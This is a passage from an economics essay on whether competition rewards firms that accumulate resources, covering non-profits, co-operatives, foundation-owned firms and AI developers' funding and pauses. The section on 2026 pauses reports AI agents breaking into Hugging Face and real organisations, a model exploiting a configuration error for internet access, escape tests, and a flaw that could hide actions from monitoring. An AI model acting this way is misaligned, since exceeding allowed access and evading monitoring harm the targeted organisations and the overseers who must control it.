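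In a 2008 paper, Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill sorted listed US companies by how much their total assets had grown over a year, then compared their later share returns. Between 1968 and 2003, the slowest-growing tenth of companies returned about 20 percentage points a year more than the fastest-growing tenth, counting every company equally. The gap was smaller among large companies but did not disappear.

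One interpretation is that managers waste money, as Jensen argued, and investors are slow to notice. Another is that companies expand most when investors are content with low returns, in which case the low returns that follow are not a sign of waste. Either way, shareholders' returns do not measure the resources a company controls. A company that buys a rival of the same size by issuing new shares doubles its assets. If its shares then fall by 10 per cent, shareholders have lost money, but the managers still control nearly twice as much as before. The study is therefore good evidence that fast accumulation often disappoints investors, but much weaker evidence that it makes firms shrink or fail. Disappointed investors may eventually refuse to provide more money, which matters most to a firm that cannot pay for growth out of its own earnings.

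### Cash in a crisis

The evidence on cash reserves is more favourable to accumulation. In 2010 Laurent Frésard found that US manufacturers with more cash than their rivals went on to gain market share. This might be because good firms have both more cash and better products, so he also looked at what happened when cuts to import tariffs suddenly increased foreign competition. Firms that already had large reserves still gained on the others, especially where rivals struggled to raise money. This agrees with the theory that a firm with large cash reserves can outlast or intimidate a rival that depends on outside investors.

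Financial strength can also matter more than efficiency. Luigi Zingales showed this in a 1998 study of American trucking firms, which faced much tougher competition after the government deregulated the industry in 1980. Firms with heavy debts were less likely to survive than equally efficient firms that had borrowed less. Debt, like a lack of cash, reduces the losses a firm can absorb. The firms had borrowed before deregulation, when debt was much less risky, so some efficient firms failed because their finances suited the old market.

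Firms that expect trouble save more, which makes it easy to underestimate the benefit of reserves. Viral Acharya, Sergei Davydenko and Ilya Strebulaev pointed out in 2012 that lenders often charge cash-rich companies higher interest rates. The cash makes default less likely in the short term. But many of these companies saved because their business was risky, and over a longer period they can be more likely to default than companies that saw no need to save.

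Firms with a lot of capital, such as machinery and buildings, are also less likely to close than equally productive firms with little, though the reason may be different. If equipment would fetch almost nothing second-hand, the owner may do better to use it until it wears out than to sell it. A large, unproductive firm can therefore stay in business for years without being a strong competitor.

Jensen's argument and the evidence on reserves are compatible, because extra cash is worth less to a firm the more it already has. The first few million may carry a spectacle maker through a recession, while later millions pay for shops in bad locations. Dutta and Radner's profit maximiser stops accumulating for the same reason. Competition seems to favour firms that have enough money to survive a bad period when their rivals do not, rather than firms that accumulate as much as possible.

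### Unrecorded aims and missing firms

Company accounts show what a firm earned and often what it paid out, but not why. The studies above can therefore show whether firms that behave in a certain way grow or survive, but they cannot show that objectives make no difference. Showing that would require comparing firms whose owners are known to have different aims, for example companies owned by charities with other companies.

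Many firms are also missing from the data. Bottazzi and colleagues could not study firms entering or leaving the market, and Dosi and colleagues could not tell a firm that had closed from one with incomplete records. Both teams left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. These gaps are serious because about half of new firms close within five years.

Leaving failed firms out of the data can make accumulation look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 bold firms and 100 cautious ones each start with £1 million. The bold firms reinvest everything in risky expansion, and 60 of them fail and lose all their capital. The other 40 grow by 12 per cent a year. Only five of the cautious firms fail, and the rest grow by 4 per cent a year. After ten years, the surviving bold firms have about £3.1 million each, or £124 million in total. The surviving cautious firms have about £1.5 million each, but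 £141 million in total. Anyone who looked only at the average survivor would wrongly conclude that bold expansion was the better way to accumulate capital.

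## Comparisons of firms with different owners and purposes

A firm's legal form gives a clue to its objectives. A non-profit hospital cannot pay its surplus to private owners, a worker co-operative is accountable to its staff, and a foundation has a charter that defines what its money is for. When such firms sell the same things as ordinary companies, researchers can check whether these firms survive, grow as large as their rivals, and keep their purpose as they grow.

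### Valuing output for its own sake

Lakdawalla and Philipson (2006), in *The nonprofit sector and industry performance*, argue that non-profit firms have a competitive advantage over for-profit ones. Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001), in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, explain why. If the market price is p and a firm is willing to give up an amount a of profit to supply one more unit, it chooses the same output as a profit maximiser that faces a price of p + a, or one that faces p but has costs lower by a per unit.

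Suppose a spectacle maker's annual cost, in millions of pounds, is 16 plus the square of its output in millions of pairs. The cost per pair is lowest at 4 million pairs, where it is £8, and competition between profit maximisers brings the price down to that level. A foundation that would pay £2 to get spectacles to one more person acts as if the price were £2 higher:

| | Profit maximiser, price £8 | Foundation, price £8 | Foundation, price £6 |
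|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs made | 4 million | 5 million | 4 million |
| Cost per pair | £8.00 | £8.20 | £8.00 |
| Profit or loss | £0 | −£1 million | −£8 million |
| Value the foundation puts on supplying the pairs | – | £10 million | £8 million |

At £8, the foundation's firm is larger than its rivals, has higher costs and loses money, but the foundation thinks the loss worthwhile. The firm would stay in business at any price down to £6, whereas profit maximisers leave once the price falls below £8. If there were enough such firms to supply every customer, no for-profit firm would remain. Philipson and Lakdawalla infer that where both kinds of firm exist, firms that value output must be scarce.

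High costs are therefore weak evidence that a non-profit is badly run. A firm that values output still produces any given quantity as cheaply as it can, but one that values an input, such as jobs for local people, uses more of that input than the cheapest method requires.

But the advantage is in winning customers, and the foundation loses money to win them. Somebody has to cover a loss of £1 million a year at the higher price and £8 million at the lower one. Philipson and Lakdawalla regard donors as investors who take their return in kind and have as much reason as other investors to back well-run firms. A firm with such donors could take over the whole market without accumulating any resources. Friedman set this case aside when he said that an unprofitable business needs resources from outside.

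Philipson and Lakdawalla acknowledge that donations provide only a small share of capital in much of American health care, so the advantage of non-profits there probably comes more from tax. Non-profits pay less tax on income and property, which would help them even if their managers cared only about money. In an earlier working paper, *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, they separate what a firm's decision-makers want from the legal status they choose. The number of non-profits in an industry does not show which of the two explains their presence.

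The theory is also hard to test using market shares. Non-profits dominate short-term hospital care in the United States, while for-profit firms dominate nursing homes. The theory fits both industries if people who value output are plentiful in hospital care and scarce in nursing homes, but that difference is inferred from the mix of firms the theory is supposed to explain.

### Hospitals with for-profit rivals

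If competition weakens a hospital's purpose, non-profit hospitals should behave differently where they have more for-profit rivals. Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols tested this in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* Klein (2007) reports in *The Nature of the (Nonprofit) Firm* that they found non-profits with more for-profit competition were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. For-profit hospitals tended to offer the same services whatever other for-profit hospitals nearby were doing.

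One possible reason is that hospitals use profits from some patients to cover losses on others. Suppose a hospital earns $10 million a year from heart surgery and spends it on a psychiatric emergency unit that loses $10 million. If a for-profit hospital opens nearby and attracts half the heart patients, the first hospital can cover only half the unit's losses. It then has to cut the unit or find another profitable service, even if its trustees care as much about psychiatric patients as before.

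Horwitz and Nichols found that for-profit rivals had no significant effect on non-profit hospitals' operating margins, so these hospitals may have protected their finances by changing what they did. That would support the severe reading of the claim, that competition removes purposes that require spending now, but not conclusively. For-profit companies may choose areas with many well-insured patients, where any hospital would offer more profitable services. Horwitz and Nichols think their results best fit hospitals that maximise their own output. A hospital with that goal could change which illnesses it treats and still treat as many patients as before.

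A change in Californian hospital funding provides stronger evidence. From 1990, hospitals could receive large additional payments if they treated enough poor patients. Mark Duggan reported in 2000 that private non-profit hospitals responded to this incentive as strongly as for-profit ones. He also reported that, although the non-profits had no shareholders seeking dividends, they mostly added the money to their financial assets instead of spending it on better care.

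Other evidence suggests that non-profits and for-profits are similar. *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?* (2017) notes that earlier research had not convincingly shown consistent, meaningful differences between them. Similar behaviour today could mean either that competition forced non-profits to behave like businesses or that their managers wanted much the same things as for-profit managers from the start.

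Non-profit hospitals survive, and Philipson and Lakdawalla report that non-profits tend to operate on a larger scale than for-profit firms in the same industry. Non-profit hospitals are also less likely to be taken over. The Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership* reports that hospital systems acquired 4.8 per cent of for-profit hospitals each year, and that the rate for similar non-profits was 2 percentage points lower. Poor financial results made a non-profit more likely to be acquired, though the effect was weaker than for a for-profit hospital. The quality of its services and the amount of charitable care it provided made no difference, so takeovers put some pressure on non-profits to stay solvent but none to keep their purpose.

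### Firms that their workers run

Economic theory gives several reasons to expect worker-managed firms to fail. One is that members usually lose their claim on the firm's profits when they leave. Suppose a £1,000 machine brings in £150 a year for twenty years. It will bring in only £750 before a member who retires in five years leaves, so that member would rather have the £1,000 in wages. A shareholder in an ordinary company could sell the shares after five years at a price that reflected the remaining fifteen years of revenue. Members may also find it hard to borrow, because lenders worry that members will pay themselves high wages and leave too little to repay the loan.

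Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, tested this prediction with monthly social security records from Uruguay. The paper covers 29,125 firms that started between 1997 and 2009, including 223 worker-managed ones. He counted a co-operative as worker-managed if it started with no more than one hired employee for every five members. By the end of the period, 40 per cent of the worker-managed firms had closed, compared with 53 per cent of the others.

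The raw figures overstate the survival advantage of worker-managed firms. Uruguayan law required these firms to have at least six members, whereas 84 per cent of conventional firms started with fewer than six workers, and very small firms fail more often. Worker-managed firms also paid no employer's payroll tax on their members' wages. Burdín therefore left out firms that started with fewer than six workers, and controlled for each firm's tax burden, initial size, initial average wage, industry and year of founding. At any given age, a worker-managed firm was still 29 per cent less likely to close than a conventional one.

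Burdín found that the survival advantage of worker-managed firms in Uruguay was, if anything, slightly larger in the boom of 2004 to 2007 than in the economic crisis of 1999 to 2002. This counts against the explanation that members refuse to close a failing firm because they would lose their jobs, since the advantage should then have been largest during the crisis, when other work was scarce. A better explanation may be that worker-managed firms kept employment steadier. Differences in how much employment fluctuated accounted for about a third of the advantage. Stable jobs may encourage workers to learn skills that are useful only in their own firm.

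In services, worker-managed firms were 46 per cent less likely to close than other firms, but in manufacturing and transport there was no significant difference. Service firms need less equipment, so difficulty in raising capital matters less to them. Founders may also have chosen worker management where they expected it to work, and unusually motivated people may have joined, which are selection effects that controls for size or tax do not remove.

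Successful co-operatives can lose their purpose by hiring employees who have no vote. To check whether this explained the results, Burdín excluded firms that averaged more than one such employee for every five members over their lifetime. The survival advantage remained, so worker-managed firms were not lasting longer merely by turning into conventional ones.

There is less evidence that worker-managed firms accumulate resources. Among the firms that survived, conventional ones added workers faster, and a 2009 survey of Uruguayan firms found that worker-managed ones used less capital and invested less. But a broader review, *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, reports that co-operatives are larger than conventional businesses, are not necessarily less capital-intensive and retain a larger share of their profits. Co-operatives could both invest less and retain more of their profits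 if they keep much of that money as a reserve to avoid cutting jobs in a bad year.

### Companies that foundations own

The closest real counterparts to the spectacle foundation are the industrial foundations of northern Europe, non-profit bodies that control businesses such as Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and Bosch. Nobody owns these foundations, so Thomsen and Rose (2002), in *Foundation ownership and financial performance*, asked whether companies need owners at all. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) lists their work among several studies that found foundation-owned companies doing as well as other companies or slightly better. Most of those studies covered only the largest foundation-owned companies. Theory suggests that such companies should do badly, because their controlling owner has no personal interest in profit and outsiders cannot take them over.

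Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. Foundation-owned firms closed or disappeared in mergers at a rate of 1.5 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for the others. The difference also appeared among large firms, but the researchers found no clear evidence that foundation-owned firms closed less often than family-owned ones. Foundation-owned firms financed 52 per cent of their assets with the owners' money instead of debt, compared with 42 per cent for the other companies. Thomsen and colleagues expected this cautious financing to help the firms survive, as in Dutta and Radner's theory.

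The invented foundation outgrew the family because it took less out of its firm. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, provide figures that bear on this for listed companies around the world between 2001 and 2020:

| Average | Foundation-owned | Similar companies with other owners |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit before depreciation, as a share of assets | 12.1% | 10.0% |
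| Annual sales growth | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Debt, as a share of assets | 21.5% | 22.8% |
| Age | 68 years | 51 years |

After controlling for size, age, industry and other differences, Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies paid out about 9 percentage points more of their profits than other companies. They also spent more on buildings and equipment, by about 1 per cent of their assets a year. Higher profits may have let them do both. Their sales grew only slightly faster than their rivals', and the foundations did not take over their industries by hoarding, as the one in the spectacle example did.

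Listed companies have shareholders besides the foundation who want dividends, which may explain the high payouts. Schröder and Thomsen also compared listed and unlisted foundation-owned companies, and found that the unlisted ones added more to their fixed assets each year. The difference was about 3 per cent of total assets. The pattern in the spectacle example may therefore be more common among unlisted companies.

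The companies that founders give to foundations are usually already successful. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had controlled their companies for 44 years on average, and that few founders could have predicted success so far ahead. They also found stronger results among companies that had passed to a foundation more than 45 years earlier. The reply is only partly convincing, because the data start in 2001. A company that a foundation took over in 1950 and ruined by 1980 could not appear in them, so the oldest group includes only companies that survived. Foundations that own companies also helped to pay for the research, as Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) published a *Corrigendum* disclosing grants from nine industrial foundations that their 2018 article had left out.

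Whether these companies keep their purpose depends on what it is. For many industrial foundations, the most important goal is to preserve the company itself, so survival and purpose are almost the same. Where the foundation also supports science or charity, it can pay for this out of dividends, so a company that funds cancer research this way can charge the same prices and use the same suppliers as its rivals. Its success supports the mild reading of the claim, in which a purpose does a firm no harm if spending on it can wait, but is little evidence about purposes that raise costs.

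Some foundations seem to influence how their companies operate. Thomsen argues in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation ownership can improve companies' environmental and social performance. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were more likely to state a purpose beyond profit, especially if the foundation was charitable. But a company can easily state a purpose without acting on it, and ratings of social performance depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

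### Companies with a public purpose in their charter

A public benefit corporation has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Anthropic has this form, as does OpenAI's main business. A certified B Corporation has passed a social and environmental assessment by B Lab, a non-profit organisation, and may or may not be a public benefit corporation. Neither status brings the tax privileges of a charity, so those privileges do not complicate comparisons that use these companies.

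In a 2019 article, Simon Parker and three co-authors studied the growth of North American companies certified by B Lab. They found that growth slowed in the short term after certification, especially in smaller and younger companies. Certification takes up managers' time and can require changes to how a company operates, which is hardest for small firms. The result does not show whether growth later recovers. Companies also choose when to apply, and some may do so just as they decide to give growth a lower priority.

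The legal form of a public benefit corporation does not seem to deter all investors. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon reported in 2021 that ordinary, profit-seeking venture capital firms were investing in young companies of this kind at significant rates. These investors may accept a public purpose, or they may expect it to make little difference. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the purpose, and under Delaware law a simple majority of them can usually vote to abandon the form.

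The online marketplace Etsy shows how a social purpose can give way to pressure from investors. It was a certified B Corporation when it listed its shares in 2015. Two years later, with costs high and the share price weak, activist investors demanded changes. The board replaced the chief executive and the company cut jobs. It then let its certification lapse, because keeping it would have required Etsy to become a benefit corporation. Etsy survived and grew much larger, so a comparison based on size and survival would count it as a successful company with a social purpose, even though it had given up its certification.

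### Why a form can last and stay rare

Worker-managed firms may be rare mainly because few people start them, which is consistent with Alchian's argument. They made up about 0.8 per cent of the new firms in Burdín's data. If that share stayed the same and worker-managed firms were always 29 per cent less likely to close, they would last about 1.4 times as long as other firms and settle at about 1.1 per cent of all firms. To make up half, they would have to last about 130 times as long as other firms. Burdín concludes that a higher failure rate can hardly explain why worker-managed firms are rare in Uruguay.

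Few people start co-operatives or foundation-owned companies because the founder bears most of the cost. An entrepreneur who sets up an ordinary company can sell it later, while one who sets up a co-operative shares control and any gains with people who may not yet have joined. A founder who gives a company to a foundation cannot take it back, and normally needs to be rich already. The law also affects whether people start these firms. Uruguay banned worker-managed firms from retail trade during the years Burdín studied, and Schröder and Thomsen describe Austria as favourable to foundation ownership and the United States and Italy as more restrictive.

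Limited access to outside equity can also keep a form of ownership small even when it can survive. A foundation that issues many new shares in its company risks losing control of it, and a non-profit hospital has no shares to sell. Suppose two equally profitable firms can each grow by 8 per cent a year from their own earnings, but one can also sell enough shares to grow by 20 per cent. After ten years, the firm that sells shares is nearly three times as large as the other, although neither has been close to failing. Access to equity matters most in industries where firms have to expand quickly, and least where they earn more profit than they can usefully invest.

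The 394 foundation-owned firms in Thomsen and colleagues' data were under 1 per cent of the companies in the comparison, but they averaged 817 employees each, compared with 38 for companies in general. On those averages, they employed roughly one worker in seven. Much of their growth probably happened before foundations owned them, since founders tend to hand over companies that are already large.

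## Case evidence from AI developers

AI developers can be compared in the same way as foundations, co-operatives and ordinary companies, though less precisely. They compete for the same researchers, buy chips from the same few suppliers and sell similar products, but they have different legal forms and stated purposes. If competition rewards accumulation whatever the resources are for, all of these developers should be gathering capital and computing power, and any that choose not to should become less important.

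### Six developers

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build AI far more capable than people, and planned to sell nothing until the company had built it. The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in China in 2023. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014.

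Anthropic's financial figures in the table come from its October 2026 prospectus and the share sale that followed, as reported in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Most of the other figures come from the developers themselves. A dagger (†) marks those based on unnamed sources.

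| Developer | Stated purpose | Legal form | Capital raised or spent | Computing power | Data and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | $122 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026 | About $600 billion of spending planned by 2030 (February 2026)† | Licensed News Corp's articles in a deal worth over $250 million (2024)† |
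| Anthropic | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects most directors | $141.1 billion before its flotation, then about $119.5 billion in share sales (November 2026) | At least $417 billion committed (October 2026) | Bought and scanned millions of books; agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies (2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence as its only product | Private company | About $3 billion (November 2025) | Google's chips, amount undisclosed (2025) | Lost a co-founder to Meta (2025) |
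| DeepSeek | AGI | Private company | Money from its founder's hedge fund, amount undisclosed (2024) | 2,048 Nvidia chips to train its V3 model (2024) | Hires many recent graduates; Anthropic accuses it of harvesting Claude's answers (2026) |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Listed company under its founder's control | $72 billion of capital spending in 2025; $115–135 billion planned for 2026 (January 2026) | A one-gigawatt data centre planned for 2026 | Paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive (2025) |
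| Ai2 | Open AI research for the public good | Non-profit | $152 million from the US government and Nvidia (2025) | 1,024 Nvidia chips to train its Olmo 3 model (2025) | Publishes its training data |

The entries for computing power give only a sense of scale, because some are spending plans and others are chips used for one model. But Meta is an ordinary company and Anthropic's directors must weigh the benefit of humanity, and both are spending on a scale that few companies in any industry have matched. This fits the claim that whether a company accumulates resources doesn't depend on its purpose.

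Ai2 is the clearest exception. It still trains models and gives them away, as its purpose requires, but its grant equals only about 0.13 per cent of the proceeds of Anthropic's share sale. Ai2 is barely a competitor by share of wealth, the measure used in the formal models.

DeepSeek is harder to classify because it approached the frontier without outside investors but still had considerable resources. At the time of a 2024 interview, it was funded by profits that its founder, Liang, had made elsewhere. Liang said in the interview that the company had no plans to raise money soon and that its problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

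### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would not need to earn a financial return. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI has since said that it received less than $140 million in cash donations. It has also said that its leaders realised in 2017 that building AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

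In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm controlled by its non-profit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said that it needed money for computing power and skilled staff, and that it knew of no legal form that would let it raise enough and still serve its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

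By the end of 2024 the cap had become an obstacle to raising money. OpenAI wrote that it again had to raise "more capital than we'd imagined", that large companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, on terms that could halve the sum if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

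OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 per cent and the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times the cash it had received in donations.

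In its 2019 explanations, OpenAI mainly described what its work would cost, which is the argument from usefulness. By 2024 it was also citing what other companies spent, which is the argument from rivalry. What happened next fits both readings of the claim about competition. The foundation, which can wait before spending most of its wealth, has grown enormously wealthier. OpenAI abolished the cap on returns, which had made it harder to raise money immediately.

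The company's stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, because managers who wanted to run a bigger company would also have said that the mission needed money. SoftBank's terms are better evidence, since under them keeping the old form could have cost the company up to $20 billion. Without the attorneys general, the non-profit might have lost control, so law as well as competition helped shape the form that emerged.

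### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic has said it had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude a few months later.

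In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. But staying near the frontier took more and more money. In July 2025 *Wired* published a message to Anthropic's staff in which Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He disliked the prospect of enriching dictators, but wrote that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital.

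In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the change, the company replaced it with non-binding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. It also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that a company that paused by itself would leave frontier development to others. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion.

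The coincidence does not show that investors asked for the change. But Kaplan's explanation closely matches the race models, in which a firm gains little by slowing down alone. It also supports the severe reading of the claim. The pledge expressed a purpose that could have required an immediate sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge because its rivals had made no similar sacrifice.

Anthropic did accept another cost that month when it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for Anthropic by then, but the label also threatened its business with other government suppliers. A company that cared only about revenue might have allowed both uses.

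Anthropic's governance now gives it some protection from shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The founders own only about 10 per cent of the shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). An activist investor therefore could not force a change of direction the way investors did at Etsy, and nobody could make the kind of takeover bid that Hart and Zingales feared.

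The safeguards depend on the people who hold these powers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Experts the Associated Press interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) thought the company had wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

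A company whose directors are protected from shareholders must also meet its obligations to suppliers. TechCentral.ie calculates that Anthropic's firm commitments for chips and servers equal nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. At its pace in October, they equal about five years. Anthropic must pay whatever happens to its business. The commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which makes a rival chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A company with commitments this large cannot easily decide to grow more slowly, even if its directors come to think that doing so would be safer.

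### Pauses and a shelved model

The best evidence on the other side comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. In July OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

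OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that this second pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found new flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October. In a separate review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

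In September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it in internal tests. On 31 August, six months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic said that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

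These decisions show that developers can sometimes slow down despite competition. They are weaker evidence that the developers put purpose ahead of profit, because each decision followed a fault that could have led to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The developers may have cared about safety, but a firm that cared only about profit would have had reason to do the same.

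The pauses also applied to training and testing, while fundraising continued. On 29 September, two days before OpenAI resumed training, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus eight weeks after it announced its own pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked for restraint that went beyond repairing faults. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate on the same aim. Anthropic immediately committed to having the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment.

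Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out the rest of this "pacing" unless the whole industry takes part. He also concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use its AI to build better AI. In his proposal, Amodei therefore accepts much of the argument from rivalry. He assumes that one company cannot safely ignore competition, and tries to change what all of them do. In the race models, a firm that feared a catastrophe would want this, although a leading company that hoped to hold back its challengers might also favour a slower race.

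### Whether the pauses cost them ground

Neither company had obviously fallen behind by early December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October. Its shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, and rose 17 per cent on the first day. Early reports put the total raised at about $107 billion, but EconoTimes gives a final figure of $119.5 billion, after the sale closed with more shares than first announced.

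Investors did not visibly discount Anthropic's shares because of its legal form. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's duty to weigh a public benefit might lead some investors to value the shares less, but they sold above the company's target range. They might have sold for even more without the public purpose, but there is no otherwise identical company to compare it with.

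OpenAI's revenue is less certain because the figures come from unnamed people. Axios reported in September that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. According to The Paypers, a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The two figures may measure different things, or one may be wrong. Both are above the roughly $40 billion reported in August, during the first pause.

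OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from about $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, but it would be rash to blame the pauses, because valuations were falling across the sector. Prospective investors also cut their estimates for Anthropic, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in November.

Anthropic's growth had slowed before that. Its revenue rose by 145 per cent from the first quarter to the second, but by 45 per cent from the second to the third, the period that included its pause. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to Anthropic models that customers disliked and to the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. He thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, even though OpenAI had paused too. If he is right, the quality of each company's models mattered much more than pausing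 some kinds of training for a few weeks.

The pauses were short. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by about four months, TechCentral.ie reports. An 11-day pause takes up less than a tenth of that lead. A four-month pause could erase it and might severely reduce sales, since more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals. The full effect of the autumn pauses is not yet visible, because a model usually reaches customers months after its training begins.

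In the longest delay among these cases, Anthropic kept Claude from the public for roughly a year, starting in 2022. ChatGPT became a household name in the meantime. Anthropic survived the delay, and four years later its revenue is probably higher than OpenAI's. But hardly anyone was paying for chatbots in 2022, and a developer that delayed its release by a year now would be abandoning a market worth tens of billions of dollars.

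### How a social purpose would change prices

Pauses are rare, but developers set prices all the time. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, work out what a company with a social purpose should charge, which gives a benchmark for recognising one. They start from a standard rule for a firm with market power and add one term, M:

(price − cost of one more unit) ÷ price = M ÷ elasticity of demand.

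The elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. For a profit maximiser, M equals 1. Valuing wider access to AI makes M lower, and wanting to slow the replacement of workers makes it higher.

Suppose an AI service costs £10 to provide and the elasticity of demand is 3. A profit maximiser charges £15. A company that would give up £1 of profit to create £2 of value for the economy has an M of one half and charges £12. It sells almost twice as much and makes about 22 per cent less profit. These prices apply in the long run, when workers no longer compete with the AI. For the earlier period when they do, Lehr and Restrepo put the markup over cost at about 32 per cent for the profit maximiser and 15 per cent for the other company, if the AI does a job at half the cost of a person.

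A company that cares equally about wider welfare and the stability of wages would initially charge a markup of 33 per cent on AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15 per cent on AI that replaces highly paid ones. The markups differ almost entirely because the company wants to avoid large percentage falls in wages. The aim of reducing inequality has little effect on the price, partly because low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. The average American cashier, for example, lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income.

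AI prices have fallen steeply, which might suggest a social purpose. Morningstar, an investment research company, calculates that processing a given amount of text at a given quality cost $17 at the end of 2024 and costs 50 cents now. OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80 per cent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20 per cent in September.

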